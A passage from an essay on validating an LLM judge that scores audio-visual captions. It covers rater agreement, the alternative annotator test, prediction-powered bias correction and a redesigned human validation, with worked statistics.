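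| Captions | Average score (as a fraction of 10) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Vague | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Wrong | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among several raters. Niu and colleagues don't explain whether their raters were different LLMs or repeated runs of one.

The averages are in the right order, and Niu and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable, but the gaps between the averages are less reassuring. Vague captions scored on average only 0.11 more than captions for other recordings, and the kappa of 0.17 means that the scores for vague captions were barely consistent. The scale also seems compressed, since correct rewordings lost 0.22 and wrong captions still scored 0.13. Some wrong captions may have deserved a little credit, though, because two random recordings can both contain speech.

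Compression of this kind would make the gap in the Maryland result look smaller than it is. Suppose the Maryland judge also gave 0.78 to perfect captions and 0.13 to worthless ones, with scores rising linearly in between. The averages of 0.60 and 0.23 would then correspond to true scores of 0.72 and 0.15, and the gap would grow from 0.37 to 0.57. The Maryland judge gave some of the printed captions exactly 0 or 1, so its scale is probably less compressed than this, but Selvakumar and colleagues didn't measure the compression.

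A check against known answers works only if the researcher has the answers right. Niu and colleagues checked theirs by having listeners choose the better of two captions for a recording. They preferred the benchmark's reference caption to a vague one in 94.2% of 52 pairs and to a wrong one in 97.9% of 47 pairs.

Real captions are rarely entirely right or wrong, so a test for the Maryland judge should change one thing at a time, as *ContextRef* did with image descriptions. One of the printed sound references describes a man talking and then whistling while guitar music plays. The expected scores below count each sound equally and use the penalty for an invented sound from the car example in the judge's prompt.

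| Caption | What changes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A man talks, then whistles, over guitar music | Only the wording | 1 |
| A man talks over guitar music | One of three sounds is missing | About 0.67 |
| A man talks, then whistles, over guitar music, and a dog barks | One sound is invented | About 0.8 |
| A man with a guitar looks as if he might be singing | A guess from the picture replaces the sounds | 0 |
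| A dog chases a chicken. A man talks, then whistles, over guitar music | A description of an unrelated picture comes first | 1 |

The last caption matters most for the study's main result, because captions for counterfactual clips usually describe an unrelated picture. If mentioning the chicken lowers the score, the judge gives lower scores to captions for counterfactual clips for a reason unrelated to sound. The fourth caption would show whether the baby example leads the judge to reward guesses.

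Fifty references with five captions each would take 250 calls to the judge, half as many as scoring the sound of all 500 clips once. If the effect of an edit varied between references with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average across the 50 references would have a standard error of 0.03, small enough to detect a bias of 0.06.

Errors introduced by editing captions are more clear-cut than the ones models make, so a judge may do better on edited captions than in real use. The test also assumes the reference is correct, so a judge could get a perfect score and still penalize a caption for mentioning wind that is audible in the clip but missing from the reference.

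### Whether the judge could replace a rater

A researcher who has human ratings can test whether the judge is as good as an additional human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a formal procedure for this. It holds out one rater at a time, as He and colleagues did with code summaries, and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters.

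For scores on a continuous scale, the closeness of the judge to the other raters on caption $i$, with rater $j$ held out, is

$$S_{ij} = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq j}(J_i-H_{ik})^2}$$

where $J_i$ is the judge's score, $H_{ik}$ is rater $k$'s score and $m$ is the number of raters. Putting $H_{ij}$ in place of $J_i$ gives the closeness of the held-out rater. Whichever is closer wins the caption, and a tie counts as a win for both.

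Suppose three raters give a caption 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the judge gives it 0.7. With the first rater held out, the judge's root-mean-square distance from the other two is 0.10 and the held-out rater's is 0.22, so the judge wins. With the second held out, both distances are 0.16, which is a tie. With the third held out, the judge's distance is 0.16 and the rater's is 0.25, so the judge wins again.

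Let $d_j$ be the share of captions that rater $j$ wins minus the share that the judge wins, and let $s_j$ be the standard deviation of this difference over the $n$ captions. The test statistic is

$$t_j = \frac{d_j-\varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

The judge beats rater $j$ if $t_j$ is far enough below zero. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest values of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After a correction for testing several raters at once, the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

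Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than a person. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15 and enough captions, a judge could win on 45% of the captions, compared with 55% for each rater, and still pass.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, with 30 as the minimum for the t-test. More items may be necessary for a judge that is only as good as the raters. If the judge did better than each student on half the captions and worse on the other half, it would narrowly pass with 200 captions and fail with 100.

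Their experiments also add to the mixed evidence on scored examples. They added four random human-labeled examples to the prompts of four judges and repeated the test on 100 random selections of three raters and 100 items. The table shows the average share of raters that each judge beat on two of the five datasets, the expert ratings in SummEval and a set of ratings of the emotional support that LLMs give to queer young people.

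| Judge | Summaries, no examples | Summaries, four examples | Emotional support, no examples | Emotional support, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With the examples, judges beat a larger share of the raters in only 13 of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, and GPT-4o did worse with them on four of the five datasets. Calderon and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they write that the examples improved nearly all the judges.

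The gains on summaries were large because the examples led the judges to give more 5s. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for factual consistency, while most of the judges without examples gave a 5 only about 30% of the time.

The same imbalance can let a poor judge pass the test. Mistral 7B's scores for the summaries correlated with the experts' at only 0.12, but it passed on consistency because, like the experts, it gave mostly 5s. A judge that gave 0 for sound to every counterfactual caption could pass the same way if most of them deserve 0. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores. Reporting a rank correlation alongside the result would also reveal such a judge.

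Two raters are enough to run the procedure but too few to trust the result. If one student gives a caption 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8, a judge that gives any score in between is closer to each student than the students are to each other, so it outperforms both. The judge would also need to beat only one of the two students to pass. Selvakumar and colleagues could still run the test on their existing ratings, but a third rater would make it much more informative.

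The test should also be run separately for each use of the judge. In the Maryland study, that means testing sound and picture separately on each kind of clip, which makes twelve comparisons with three raters. A judge that passes could still be 0.05 too harsh on one kind of clip.

### Correcting the average

Human ratings can also be used to estimate the judge's average error and remove it. The corrected average is the judge's average over all $N$ captions plus the average difference between the human and judge scores on the $n$ captions that people rated:

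$$\hat\theta = \bar J_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-J_i)$$

Suppose the judge gives 250 counterfactual captions an average score of 0.23 for sound. People rate a random 100 of them and, on average, score these 0.05 higher than the judge does. Adding this difference to the judge's average gives a corrected average of 0.28.

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a small set of measurements with many machine predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, and they are narrower when the predictions are more accurate.

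The standard error has to account for the overlap between the two parts, since the 100 rated captions are also in the judge's average. Let $D = H - J$, with variance $\sigma_D^2$. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}+\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(J,D)}{N} = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{N}+\sigma_D^2\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The second form follows from $H = J + D$. Its first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people had rated all 250 captions, and its second term is the uncertainty added by rating only 100.

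If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and correlate at 0.7, then $\sigma_D^2$ = 2 × 0.0625 × 0.3 = 0.0375. The variance is 0.000250 + 0.000225 = 0.000475, which gives a standard error of 0.022 and a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.32. The judge's own average of 0.23 is just below that interval.

Adding the judge improves this precision only as much as about 32 more human ratings would. The 100 human ratings alone would have a standard error of 0.025. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses the case where the rated items are a separate sample. The variances of the two parts then add, and with these numbers the standard error would be 0.025, no better than with the human ratings alone.

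*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight, $\lambda$, to give the judge. For a random sample of rated captions, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{unrated}}-\bar J_{\text{rated}})$$

This starts from the human average and adjusts it if the judge scored the unrated captions higher or lower than the rated ones. With a weight of 0, the judge has no effect. The simple correction above uses a weight of 0.6, the share of captions that people didn't rate, but the best weight in this example is 0.42. Using that weight lowers the standard error to 0.021, about what 142 human ratings would give.

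*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when unrated items far outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings a judge can save is about the square of its Pearson correlation with human raters. A correlation of 0.8 saves about 64% of the ratings, 0.4 saves about 16% and 0.2 saves about 4%.

Gao and colleagues study comparisons between translation systems, where the relevant correlation is between differences in score. If two models caption the same clips, this correlation measures how closely the difference between the judge's scores for each pair of captions tracks the difference between the human ratings. For two similar models, it could be far lower than the judge's overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, using the judge would reduce the number of human ratings needed by 9%.

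With a weak judge and very few ratings, the correction is mostly noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the method can then do worse than human ratings alone, and sets a minimum of 15 rated items. The guarantee that a tuned weight never loses precision holds only for large samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which proposes its own correction, likewise finds an advantage over human ratings alone only when the judge is accurate enough.

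The correction also depends on which captions people rate. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn that every method gives biased estimates if an item's chance of being labelled depends on what its label would be. For example, if people skipped the captions they found hardest to score, the correction could be wrong for the unrated captions. Song and colleagues also found that confidence intervals become too narrow when researchers reuse a model's training data for the correction. Tuning a judge's prompt on the same captions used to estimate its error carries a similar risk.

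*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to ranked results. It recommends accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias, rather than trying to build better judges as most earlier work did. For the Maryland study, such a correction would be more useful than a higher rho. Each kind of clip needs its own correction. If the factual average needed no correction and the counterfactual average rose to 0.28 after correction, the gap would be 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.38.

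The corrected figure estimates the average score that the same kind of raters would have given all the captions. If those raters see only text, errors in the references still affect the figure. If they hear the clips, the correction also removes the average effect of faulty references.

### Why agreement between judges is weaker evidence

A second LLM judge costs much less than human raters, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Researchers nonetheless often take agreement between judges as a sign that both are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of figures are average correlations between pairs of raters.

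| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Expected for a judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |

The last column is the square root of the product of the first two. A judge and a person should correlate at about this level if they measure the same quality and differ only by independent random errors. For the first two qualities, the actual correlation is much lower, which noisy human ratings can't explain. The judges agree partly on something that people don't consider, or consider less important.

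Mukherjee and colleagues suspect this comes from overlapping training data and similar training methods. On the task's requirements, which a rater can verify, the judges reached 88% of the correlation between two people, compared with 58% and 66% on the other qualities.

Scoring a caption against a reference is closer to the verifiable case. But the Maryland judge also has to spot invented content, and the five judges did poorly at that, although they may have had less to check the answers against than a reference caption provides.

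Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because averaging their scores cancels only the errors they don't share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combined judges moved towards what the judges had in common rather than towards the human scores. Feng and colleagues report that panels of judges improved consistency by up to 15%, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

A second judge is still useful for narrower purposes. If scores from a judge outside the Qwen family show the same gap between factual and counterfactual clips, bias towards Qwen captions is unlikely to explain it. Captions that the two judges score very differently are also worth checking by ear, since at least one judge must be wrong. They shouldn't be used to correct the average, though, because they aren't a random sample.

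### The Maryland validation redesigned

The two Maryland students each rated 200 captions, for a total of 400 ratings. With that many ratings, five raters could all rate the same 80 captions, three after watching the clips with sound and two after reading only the text.

The 80 captions should be a random sample of those used for the main result, with 40 by Qwen2.5-Omni for each kind of clip. The researchers should settle the judge's prompt before drawing the sample. They should exclude the clips in the prompt's examples and any captions they used to adjust the prompt.

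The three listeners would score each caption without a reference. They would judge the sound from the soundtrack alone and the picture from the muted video, so that seeing a dog doesn't influence what they hear. Playing each ten-second clip twice takes 27 minutes per listener. A few reference captions mixed in with the candidates would show how accurate the references are. In *MECAT*, 20 audio professionals rated how well the benchmark's captions matched the recordings. For clips with only sound effects, 26% of the ratings were below "basic match", compared with 5% for speech.

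The two readers would see the same texts as the judge: one sound reference when scoring sound, and the picture reference only when scoring the picture. A disagreement between the judge and the readers would then suggest a problem in comparing the texts, while a disagreement between the readers and the listeners would suggest a problem in the references.

| Change | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|
| Three raters who see and hear the clips | Whether the references omit or misdescribe what is in the clip |
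| Two readers with the same texts as the judge | Whether extra information caused their disagreements with the judge |
| Agreement within each group of raters | Whether inconsistent raters limited the correlation |
| Separate results for factual and counterfactual clips | Whether pooling raised the correlation |
| Signed bias and mean absolute error alongside rho | Whether the judge is too harsh or lenient on one kind of clip |
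| Averages corrected with the listeners' scores | Whether the gap between 60% and 23% has the right size |
| Examples and adjustment captions kept out of the sample | Whether the prompt was fitted to the test captions |
| Captions with one sound removed or added | How much each fault costs |
| A second judge from another model family | Whether a preference for Qwen captions affects the result |

The last two changes need only LLM calls. The others need no more ratings than the original study, except those for the added references.

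The main drawback is lower precision, because the sample is smaller. A rho of 0.816 would have a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.89 on 80 captions, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 on 200. Within one kind of clip, the interval for a rho of 0.70 would be 0.47 to 0.84. Eighty captions are also too few for the alternative annotator test to reliably pass a judge that is only as good as a listener, so a failure would be inconclusive.

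The corrected gap would be precise enough for the main result. Under the earlier example's assumptions, its margin of error would be about 0.09, or 0.11 if the judge's correlation with the listeners were only 0.5. Both are small compared with a gap of 0.37. Measuring smaller effects, such as the 10% fall after blocking the route from sound, would require more captions and ratings of the captions from that experiment.
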